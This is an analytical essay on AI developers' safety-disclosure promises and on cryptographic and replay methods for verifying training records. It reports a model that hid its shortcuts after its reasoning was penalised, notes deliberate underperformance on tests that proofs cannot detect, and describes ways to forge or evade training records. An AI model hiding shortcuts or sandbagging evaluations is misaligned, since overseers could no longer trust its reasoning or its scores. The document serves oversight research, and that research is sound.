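The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets deadlines for reports but not for tests at particular points in training. The company promises a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskier internal ones. If it decides between reports that an internal model could pose much greater risks than any it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

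The 30-day rule might not apply to the developer in the numerical example. It covers internal models that could pose greater risks from misalignment or from automating AI research. An ability to break into networks might add to the misalignment risk, but it wouldn't trigger a report by itself. Like California's law, the rule doesn't cover a tested checkpoint that the company only keeps in storage. Anthropic alone decides when it has reached the conclusion that starts the 30 days.

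Anthropic redacts some passages from its published risk reports and promises to disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees see the full text. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes. California's law would allow it another 30 days.

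SB 53 makes a developer's framework enforceable, but perhaps not this Anthropic policy. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. A company can therefore put its more ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both.

OpenAI also has more than one framework. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a few kinds of dangerous capability and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. An internal advisory group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on reporting to outsiders and on how OpenAI approves changes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework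 for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass before it advances to the next stage, from training to release. This is closer to disclosure throughout training than a review at release is. But the review is internal, so outsiders learn the result only if OpenAI tells them.

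Google DeepMind promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". That wording covers training, but it is too general for an outsider to say that any particular test is late.

Promises to disclose information at release matter less when companies release fewer models. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). System cards accompany releases, so during a pause the public has to rely more on the periodic reports and the 30-day rule.

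### Late tests and rewritten promises

In the best-documented case of late testing, Anthropic itself reported in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had also left some basic elicitation techniques out of certain tests, which could have made the model look less capable than it was. The policy required tests to show whether the model was a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, but the tests in one area weren't designed to do so.

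Anthropic said that the delay had produced better tests and that none of the lapses posed more than a minimal risk. Both claims are plausible, and three days is a trivial delay, but the company's remedy matters more than the lapse. It doubled the interval to six months and substituted more general requirements for the sixfold buffer and for a rule that testers should devote 1% of computing to elicitation. Anthropic argued that frequent deadlines forced its staff to rush and that specific methods soon become outdated, which also makes it hard to write tests into law. But the changes also removed the numbers that had made it possible to identify the lapses.

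Other promises changed shortly before they would have applied. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand, and later that month it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. Anthropic said that the dangers that prompted the standard came mainly from users getting around safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

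The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic had described the earlier version (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the new version, it separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic blamed the change on the speed of AI development and the lack of federal rules. It also argued in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

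On the same day, Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff. The sources cited here don't show that the model prompted the rewrite, but the coincidence illustrates why it matters when a developer can change its policy. By that date, Anthropic already knew a good deal about its strongest model, whose existence was not yet public.

The rewrite weakened Anthropic's promise to stop, but it strengthened the company's promises to disclose by adding regular risk reports and a public list of dated safety goals. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also notes that Anthropic still reports on itself, and that rivals may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

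OpenAI has made similar changes. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but objected that the document did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. It concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.

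In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the framework dated from 2023, so it made sense to update it. But a threshold set years in advance is most useful as a commitment when a model reaches it, and OpenAI could change the rules at that point.

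### A disputed threshold at Anthropic

A promise to report that a model has crossed a threshold is only as clear as the threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. Under one of the threshold's two tests, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the usual rate (two years' worth in one year) and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

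On July 8, 2026, Anthropic revised this definition so that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had proved difficult to define.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which followed in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR, which had seen the confidential version, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate for a factor of 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the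 models had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not, so the disagreement is over a close judgement and does not prove that Anthropic missed a report.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence before publication. Rodriguez summarises METR's broader 11-week study in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

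Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic removed something important, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

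On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It made the announcement in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, and it seems to have led to a statement sooner than the voluntary policy did.

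The filings also show a weakness in any deadline that starts when a developer reaches a conclusion. A developer can report a danger within 30 days of noticing it, as promised, and still report it months after it arose. On November 2, Anthropic had added that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

The announcement also leaves unclear whether Anthropic's promise to get an outside review applies yet. The company must get one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, but it says that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably hasn't crossed it. If the company can pass the threshold before any particular model does, the promise may not apply yet. In August, Anthropic believed that no model had crossed the threshold, so inviting METR went beyond what its policy automatically required.

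### Disclosures that no law required

Developers also report embarrassing or alarming findings that they could probably have kept quiet. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

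An outsider who tested only the finished model would have had little chance of discovering this. The finding is also useful to other developers, many of whom read their models' reasoning to look for misbehaviour. Google presented it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Because the disclosure supported this existing policy, Google had less to lose by publishing it than by publishing evidence of a dangerous capability.

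OpenAI's disclosure about Astra, then an unreleased model, is closer to the numerical example. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said that the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would have government agencies test the model. It cited transparency, not a legal duty, as its reason for publishing.

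In the numerical example, a developer that makes such a report loses 19. OpenAI had reason to expect a smaller loss, because no rule automatically restricts a model after a report and silence had become riskier since the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published 11 days later, discusses the two events together. The example also leaves out that news of a dangerous capability can advertise a powerful product to customers and investors.

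These cases show that developers sometimes disclose findings from the middle of development within a day. Outsiders can't work out how often this happens, because they don't know how many comparable findings the companies kept private.

### Whether reputation can enforce a promise

Fear of losing customers, staff or investors deters a developer from breaking a promise to disclose only if outsiders can see the breach and would respond to it, and the developer has enough future business to lose.

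Suppose the developer in the numerical example faces no fine and no audit, so hiding the capability is worth 19. There is a 0.2 chance that the public finds out, and discovery would cost the developer a tenth of its later earnings. Reputation is then enough to keep it honest only if those later earnings are worth at least

19 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 950,

which is as much as 95 unrestricted stages. If discovery would cost it half of its later earnings, 19 stages are enough. A developer that expects to be overtaken soon, or to win the race within a few years, has less of a future to protect.

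Visibility is the weakest of these conditions. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the previous month. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders who can't agree on whether a team exists are unlikely to know whether it tested a checkpoint on time.

Many of the known breaches came to light because the company reported them, so a developer that admits a breach can suffer more damage to its reputation than one that hides it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing that it would not keep its earlier promises, but argues that it should still face consequences because people had relied on them. He thinks the change also makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. This is reasonable, but a developer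 that expects the same penalty for openly dropping a promise as for secretly breaking it has less reason to be open. It also has a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises from the start.

A developer's staff can see more than its customers can. Anthropic lets employees report violations of its policy anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Employees who read the full risk reports could notice if the public version was misleading. In July 2026, Anthropic reduced the required readership from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because some of the information was too sensitive to share widely. The change may be justified on security grounds, but it leaves fewer people able to object if the public version is misleading.

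There is little evidence that customers punish broken safety promises, and some want fewer restrictions. On the day Anthropic rewrote its policy, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of its models, according to The Indian Express. This shows that a major customer can penalize a developer for keeping a promise, although the dispute wasn't about disclosure.

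### Were promises that outsiders could check better kept?

| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Report models' capabilities (White House) | Yes | All 16 companies did |
| Share information with governments (White House) | Only if a company published evidence | Evidence for two of 16 |
| Have a safety framework (Seoul) | Yes | Twelve companies have one, by GovAI's count |
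| Test every three months (Anthropic's early policy) | Only from Anthropic's own account | Three days late at least once; interval then doubled |
| Publish a risk report every three to six months (Anthropic) | Yes | Reports in February and August 2026 |
| Say whether the AI research threshold has been crossed (Anthropic) | Only with confidential data | Disputed for July; announced as met in November |
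| Not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Anthropic) | Partly | Withdrawn in February 2026 |

Developers have a better record on the promises that outsiders could easily check. Anthropic published its first risk report under the new policy in February 2026 and another in August, which fits its schedule. It also keeps a dated log of its policy changes, and much of the evidence against it comes from that log. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one safety goal, due in January 2027, almost three months early. The goal was to have an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that performed at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounties. Anthropic itself judged whether the method met that standard, though anyone can check the date.

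The comparison is biased, however, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so promises that companies could keep in private were bound to score worse. The easily checked promises also required less sacrifice. A company can publish a framework or a periodic report without giving up a product, whereas Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping its promise not to train dangerous models. Being easy to check may have helped get promises kept, but the smaller sacrifice could explain much of the pattern.

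Checking that a report was published on time also doesn't show that it was complete. Anthropic's August report met its deadline, but a reviewer needed confidential data to find that "less than a factor of two" meant 1.97. To check a promise to disclose test results during training in the same way, an outsider would need to know which checkpoints existed, when the developer tested them and what it found.

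## Can cryptographic records tie later training to an earlier promise?

Cryptography can prevent a developer from changing its promise or its recorded training steps later without being detected, but it can't reveal anything the developer never recorded. It works best against a developer that would backdate a policy or falsify a training history, and does little to stop one from openly refusing to keep its promise.

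### Fixing a record in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can write its disclosure policy, add a long random string so that nobody can guess the contents, and send the overseer only the hash of the two together. If the developer later hands over the policy and the random string, the overseer can recompute the hash and confirm that the policy hasn't changed.

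Cryptographers call this a commitment, but it is weaker than a commitment in the economic sense because it reveals a change without penalizing it. Here, "sealing" means the cryptographic kind. According to *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a cryptographic commitment must be binding, so the developer can't open it in two different ways, and hiding, so nobody can read it before it is opened.

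*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) describes a method that seals one binary digit at a time. Everyone knows a large prime q and two randomly drawn numbers, g and h. To seal a 0, the developer picks a secret exponent x and publishes the remainder when gˣ is divided by q. To seal a 1, it does the same with hˣ.

Suppose that q = 23, g = 2 and h = 3. A developer that seals a 0 with the exponent 5 publishes 9, because 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. Sealing a 1 with the exponent 2 also gives 9, because 3² = 9, so the overseer can't tell which number was sealed. With numbers this small, the developer could find the second exponent and later claim that it had sealed a 1. When q has hundreds of digits, no known method can find that exponent in a realistic time on an ordinary computer, so the developer can only open the seal to show the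 number it originally sealed.

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it, so altering a record from the first training stage would change every later hash. The developer could still rebuild the whole chain, so it has to send the overseer the latest hash at regular intervals. For a large collection, such as a training dataset, the developer can hash the documents in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers everything. It can then prove that one document belongs to a collection of a billion by supplying about 30 hashes.

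A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the developer wants to prove that it knows the exponent that produces 9, without revealing that the exponent is 5. All results are again remainders after division by 23.

1. The developer picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The overseer picks a random challenge, say 4.
3. The developer multiplies the challenge by its secret and adds its random number, which gives 4 × 5 + 3 = 23. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 1.
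4. The overseer checks that 2¹ equals 8 × 9⁴. Both are 2, so it accepts.

The random 3 hides the 5. A developer that didn't know the exponent could prepare an answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges, and with realistic numbers, its chance of guessing the right one would be negligible.

### Proving that a hidden policy was followed

Canetti and colleagues combine these tools in a scheme they call commit-then-prove. Someone seals secret information once and can then prove any number of statements about it. The scheme is meant for sellers, employers and others who want to bind themselves to rules without publishing them. In the simplest example, a seller seals a minimum price and later proves that a buyer's offer was too low, without revealing the price. A threshold for reporting a capability can work the same way.

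Suppose the developer in the numerical example plans to give each checkpoint 15 attempts at breaking into a test network. Before training, it decides to report any checkpoint that succeeds at least 5 times. It seals the threshold as the binary digits 0101 and proves that the first digit is 0, so the overseer knows the threshold is at most 7. Without such a proof, the developer could bind itself to a policy so lax it would never have to report anything.

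In the first stage, the model succeeds 3 times, so no report is due. To show this, the developer proves that its threshold is at least 4. A four-digit binary number is at least 4 exactly when at least one of its first two digits is 1, and a known extension of the proof above can establish that without revealing which. The overseer now knows only that the threshold is between 4 and 7. In the second stage, the model succeeds 6 times. The developer has to report this and opens the seal to show that the threshold was 5.

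At every stage, the developer should send the overseer either a report or a proof that no report was due. Sending neither would itself break the agreement, which would make it harder for a developer to hide bad news by staying silent.

A developer that trusts the overseer could give it a readable copy of the policy. Secrecy is more useful when several governments want to check the same developer, or when the details of a test would help rivals and attackers. Commit-then-prove doesn't require an intermediary to hold the secret. Canetti and colleagues recount that Goethe told his lawyer the secret minimum price of a poem, and the lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then offer exactly that price.

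The larger difficulty is verifying the test result. The first-stage proof relies on the reported count of 3 successes, which a dishonest developer could have changed from 9. A proof of inference is part of the solution. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes it as showing that a sealed model produced a given output from a given input. This prevents the developer from presenting a weaker model's result as the stronger model's.

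A break-in test also depends on how the network responds, and a biology test may depend on an expert's judgement. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that no zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that relies on outside answers of this kind, even if both sides have far more computing time than the original computation took. Their proof uses a standard idealised model of hash functions. They also show that this limit does not apply if the outside source cryptographically signs each answer. The overseer could therefore require a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute to run the test network and sign its responses. Even then, the proof would cover only what the model did, so it would not show whether a model with a low score had underperformed on purpose.

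A developer can prove only precise statements. It could prove that it gave a checkpoint 15 attempts with a fixed computing budget, but not that it had assessed risks "as appropriate", which is what companies promised in Seoul. Canetti and colleagues suggest that firms could prove to regulators that they obey a law without exposing trade secrets, provided someone can state the law formally. They concede that regulators may still need direct inspection to judge whether a firm has respected the spirit of a rule.

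The seals also depend on certain mathematical problems remaining hard. A large quantum computer could break the method with g and h, although Canetti and colleagues point to alternatives designed to resist one. AI developers may be the first to learn that a method has failed, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in December 2026. The companies named no algorithms, so there is no reason to think these schemes are affected. Still, a developer that privately found such a flaw might be able to forge its own records, so the overseer should choose the method and be able to replace it.

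Anthropic openly withdrew its promise in February 2026, and sealing the policy would not have prevented that. An overseer can tell from a failed or missing proof that a developer has broken its word, but still needs a penalty to deter developers from doing so.

### Replaying part of a training run

A record of training can also help an overseer judge persistence, because it shows whether the developer trained a later model from an earlier checkpoint or from scratch. But the overseer needs a way to check that the record is true.

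A government could check a training run by repeating all of it, but doing this for every model would take as much computing power as all the developers have combined. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checks that need less computing power. It builds on a framework that Shavit had sketched for verifying rules on large training runs. That framework defined the problem of proving a training transcript but did not solve it.

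The developer gives the overseer its training data in the order it was used, its settings and a series of checkpoints. The overseer starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed next and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly because of small differences between computers, so the overseer measures the gap relative to how far the weights moved between checkpoints. Repeating the training takes too much computation to check more than a few segments.

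The rest get a faster test based on memorisation. A model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting examples it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this by subtracting the model's prediction error on an example from its average error on unseen examples. In experiments with GPT-2 and models of up to about a billion weights, this difference was usually greatest at the checkpoint immediately after the example appeared in training.

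The test can also estimate how much data the developer skipped. It ranks examples by how much the model's memorisation of them rose during a segment. Skipped examples should rank like other unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall in the range of the lowest tenth of unseen examples. If 4% of the supposedly used examples fall in that range, the developer skipped at most about 40% of them (4 divided by 10).

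A dishonest developer might try to construct a false training history that ends at the real model. It could choose starting weights already close to the final ones, or invent data that pushes the weights toward them. Developers therefore have to fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance.

These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation a training run requires. Choi and colleagues say the checks are not provably robust and will almost certainly miss changes to a few examples. The checks also require the overseer to see confidential data and weights. Memorisation tests have particular trouble detecting added data, because a model can learn everything on the declared list and other material too.

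### Proving training without revealing it

With zero-knowledge proofs of training, developers don't have to trust the overseer with their data. Liao and colleagues produced one for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small additional matrices. Their proof covers the model's predictions, the calculation of how each new weight should change, and the change itself.

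Most of this work is multiplying large matrices. The method turns each claimed product into an equation between polynomials and checks it at a random point. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false product will almost certainly fail the check. For operations that aren't simple arithmetic, the developer proves that each result appears in a table both sides accept.

Liao and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proving a single training step took about 250 seconds at the largest size. At that rate, a fine-tuning stage of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove on the same hardware, and a run of a million steps would take nearly eight years.

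*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that seals a list of data sources together with quotas for how much of each the developer may use. The paper reports that proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds and that anyone can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. A quota could, for example, require a developer to prove that it kept a promise to use no virology papers.

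Existing proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic instead of the rounded arithmetic that AI chips perform, so they certify a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the model. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), they also reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, although they hide the data and the model.

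*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a kind of proof that takes less computation and doesn't verify the training history. It certifies that a sealed checkpoint reaches a claimed value of its training objective on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation required doesn't grow with the number of training steps. But proving that a model performs well on some material reveals little about what else it can do.

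### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine sealed records with random replay. They wanted to let researchers prove that a published model hadn't trained on its own test questions, but an overseer could use the same method to check whether a developer had trained on forbidden material. A program running beside the training software keeps a signed hash chain, which works as follows:

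1. Before training, the program records hashes of the starting weights and of the declared training procedure, along with a number that is valid for only one run.
2. Before each step, it records fingerprints of the current weights, of the optimizer state (running figures that the training procedure carries from step to step) and of the next batch of data.
3. The developer carries out the step, and the program records new fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state.
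4. The program derives a random number from the record so far, which decides whether to check the step. In the experiments, the chance of a check was 1%.
5. If the step is chosen, the program repeats it using the declared procedure and data, then compares the results.
6. When the developer saves a checkpoint, the program adds a hash of it to the chain.

The developer has to record each result before it learns whether the program will check it, which prevents it from cheating only on results that won't be checked. Each signing key also expires after one entry, so the developer can't go back and sign a different version.

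The overseer later confirms that the chain is intact, that each step began with the weights the previous one produced, that the replays matched, and that the final model is the one in the record. It can also search the fingerprints to check whether a particular passage was in the training data. A developer could use this search to show that it had left a document out, which earlier statistical methods can't do reliably. But the search looks for exact sequences of words, so it wouldn't find a paraphrase.

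Fingerprinting billions of weights at every step would normally be slow. To speed this up, Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a much smaller random matrix and hash the result. A change to the weights that doesn't change this product has to alter many of them, so a later spot check is more likely to find it.

#### Trusting the software

The scheme depends heavily on the developer being unable to tamper with the program, because the developer controls the computer it runs on. The practical version of Training Witnesses hides its signing keys in deliberately obscure code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't extract, copy or alter that code. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace this assumption but would be slower.

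The system has not had a full professional security audit. Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a valid record that concealed undeclared training data, and it failed after eight hours. This gives some reassurance for an academic leaderboard, but less for a leading developer, which could spend months on the same task with stronger models and complete control of the hardware.

The overseer also needs access to the starting weights and optimizer state, because the method doesn't restrict what they contain. A developer could secretly train a model on forbidden data and then begin an accurate record from the resulting weights. To link two stages, the overseer should check that the second record starts from a checkpoint in the first, and that the first starts from freshly randomised weights.

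#### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion weights. For the largest model, trained on two chips, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system added the least time when the chips spent much of each step exchanging data, because the program could do its copying during those exchanges. In a short comparison, training produced exactly the same results with and without the system.

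With 1% of steps checked, the system almost always detected added, removed and substituted data, provided the changes were large enough to poison a model effectively by the standards of earlier research. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, but they caught every altered version.

### How many false steps a random check catches

If the overseer replays each step with probability s, and the developer falsified k steps, the chance of catching at least one is

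1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

With s = 0.01 and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.95.

| False steps | Chance of detection, replaying 1% of steps | Chance of detection, replaying 5% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.95 | More than 0.999 |

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. Replaying 1% is therefore likely to expose a developer that trained on a large undeclared dataset, but unlikely to expose a brief addition near the end. In one of the relearning experiments, ten steps were enough to bring back most of an unlearned habit. The overseer would have to replay about 26% of the run to have a 0.95 probability of catching at least one of ten false steps. It would do better to replay a small share of pre-training and all of a short final stage.

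The calculation assumes that a replay always exposes a false step. Liu and Sharma prove that it does, apart from a negligible chance of failure, when the step leaves a false optimizer state, as training on undeclared data normally would. Their guarantee is much weaker if the developer changes only the weights, in a way designed to preserve the fingerprint, because the proof then relies on the replay comparing one randomly chosen weight. Suppose such a change must affect at least 1,000 of 2 billion weights. The guaranteed chance of catching one false step is then

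0.01 × 1,000 / 2,000,000,000,

or one in 200 million. For 300 false steps, it is still only about one in 670,000. This is a worst case, and the failed attempts to evade the fingerprint suggest that it would be hard to exploit.

A developer could cheat more simply by restarting a run until it escapes detection. With 300 false steps, each attempt has about a 5% chance of escaping, so a developer that could restart unnoticed would need about 20 attempts on average. To prevent this, each run gets its own registered number, and an abandoned run counts as a failure. But faulty hardware can also stop large runs, so an overseer would need a way to resume an honest run without giving dishonest developers another chance.

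With reliable replay, a much smaller fine could deter concealment. Suppose the developer can conceal the capability only by falsifying 300 steps in the first stage, and the overseer checks the record at the end of that stage. With a detection probability of 0.95 and persistence of 0.9, the gain from concealment is 10 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 10.45. The fine needed is 10.45 / 0.95 = 11, compared with 86 for the audit that succeeds a fifth of the time. This reduction disappears if the developer can keep an accurate training record and hide only the test result.

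### What an accurate record can leave out

A developer could keep a complete record of one run while secretly training another model elsewhere, or copy a recorded checkpoint and continue training it in secret. Finding undeclared runs requires evidence from outside the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one source of such evidence, which is fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre.

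Tests are even easier to leave out of the record than training runs, because they need far less computation. Liu and Sharma's system can record a test's inputs and outputs much as it records training steps, although their public leaderboard doesn't verify the scoring. Such a record can establish that a test took place, but not that staff hadn't already tried a better one on a copy of the checkpoint. The developer in the numerical example could discover the capability privately, then record a weaker test that misses it.

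A policy that specifies the test and its budget would make this harder, since the overseer would notice if the required test were missing or too small. But the record, like a register of planned tests, would miss incidents such as those during internal use of Mythos Preview. Look-back liability also requires evidence of what the developer knew, and staff testimony and internal messages may be more useful for that than a hash chain.

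An accurate list of approved data does not show that the resulting model is harmless, because a dangerous skill can develop from general ability. An overseer can use the record to confirm that the developer kept its promise about data, but still has to test the model.

### The distance to the largest training runs

| Work | What it checks | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Declared training data, by memorisation tests and some retraining | About 1 billion weights | As little as 1.3% of training computation |
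| Liao and colleagues | Single steps of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds of proving per step |
| Liu and Sharma | A recorded run, with 1% of steps replayed | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Pre-training, by sampled zero-knowledge proofs | Designed for 405 billion; not yet built | Estimated 2–10% of training cost |

The 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 is 200 times as large as the largest model Liu and Sharma tested. Meta trained it on 16,384 chips, while Liu and Sharma used two. If the 19% delay also applied to a $100 million run, it would add roughly $19 million to the cost, but nobody has measured the delay at that scale.

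Proving every step of such a run with existing zero-knowledge methods is infeasible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026 they proposed a design that avoids most of this work. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its procedure, data and starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results, and a device controlled by the overseer records hashes of the traffic between the developer's computers. The overseer then picks steps at random, and the developer reruns them and proves that the results match.

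The proof for each step also checks only a sample of the numbers involved. If at least 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, the probability that a random check of 4,605 entries misses all the wrong ones is about 10⁻²⁰.

This proposal comes closest to enforcing a promise throughout training. The developer can seal limits in advance on total computation, the kinds of training it will use, or the share of its data that a public classifier flags as dangerous. For computation, each proof updates a running total and fails if the total exceeds the limit. A developer that promised to stop and report after a certain amount of training could not produce valid proofs if it continued past that point.

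Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that they could have a deployable proof of concept in about three years. They list thirteen unsolved problems, the riskiest of which is proving that weight changes were calculated correctly for a model with at least a million weights. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Replaying a step also requires the chips to give identical results each time, and enforcing this slowed a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6–8.2%. One copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so saving every step of a long run would be impractical. An overseer looking back months later would therefore have to replay training from more widely spaced checkpoints.

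The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread across several data centres, or models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token. These gaps are serious because some of the largest models are of this kind, and the ability to break into networks may develop mainly during reinforcement learning. For now, the proposal would be more useful for verifying a promise about pre-training data than for tracking the capability in the numerical example.

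An overseer can check training records before zero-knowledge proofs mature. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively favors rerunning random samples of sealed records on isolated computers, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when the technology improves. Both sides could also inspect a program before it runs on confidential data. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated code that both sides could inspect. A regulator with a legal right to see training data could begin with ordinary replay, as long as it required developers to seal their records during training.

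## What can an overseer enforce when part of the training history is missing?

An overseer will often have to judge a model whose training history it can't reconstruct. The developer may have trained the model before it had any duty to keep records, lost some files, or left a secret test out of the records. The overseer can still enforce rules about the current model, but it can enforce rules about past training mainly by penalising developers that don't have the records they were required to keep.

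### Rules about the past and rules about the present

An overseer missing part of the training history can still check a rule about the current checkpoint, such as "This checkpoint must not break into the test network in 15 attempts." It needs the checkpoint, the test network and some assurance that the developer is using this checkpoint and not another. To check a rule about past conduct, such as "Report every dangerous test result," the overseer has to know which tests the developer ran, when it ran them and what it found.

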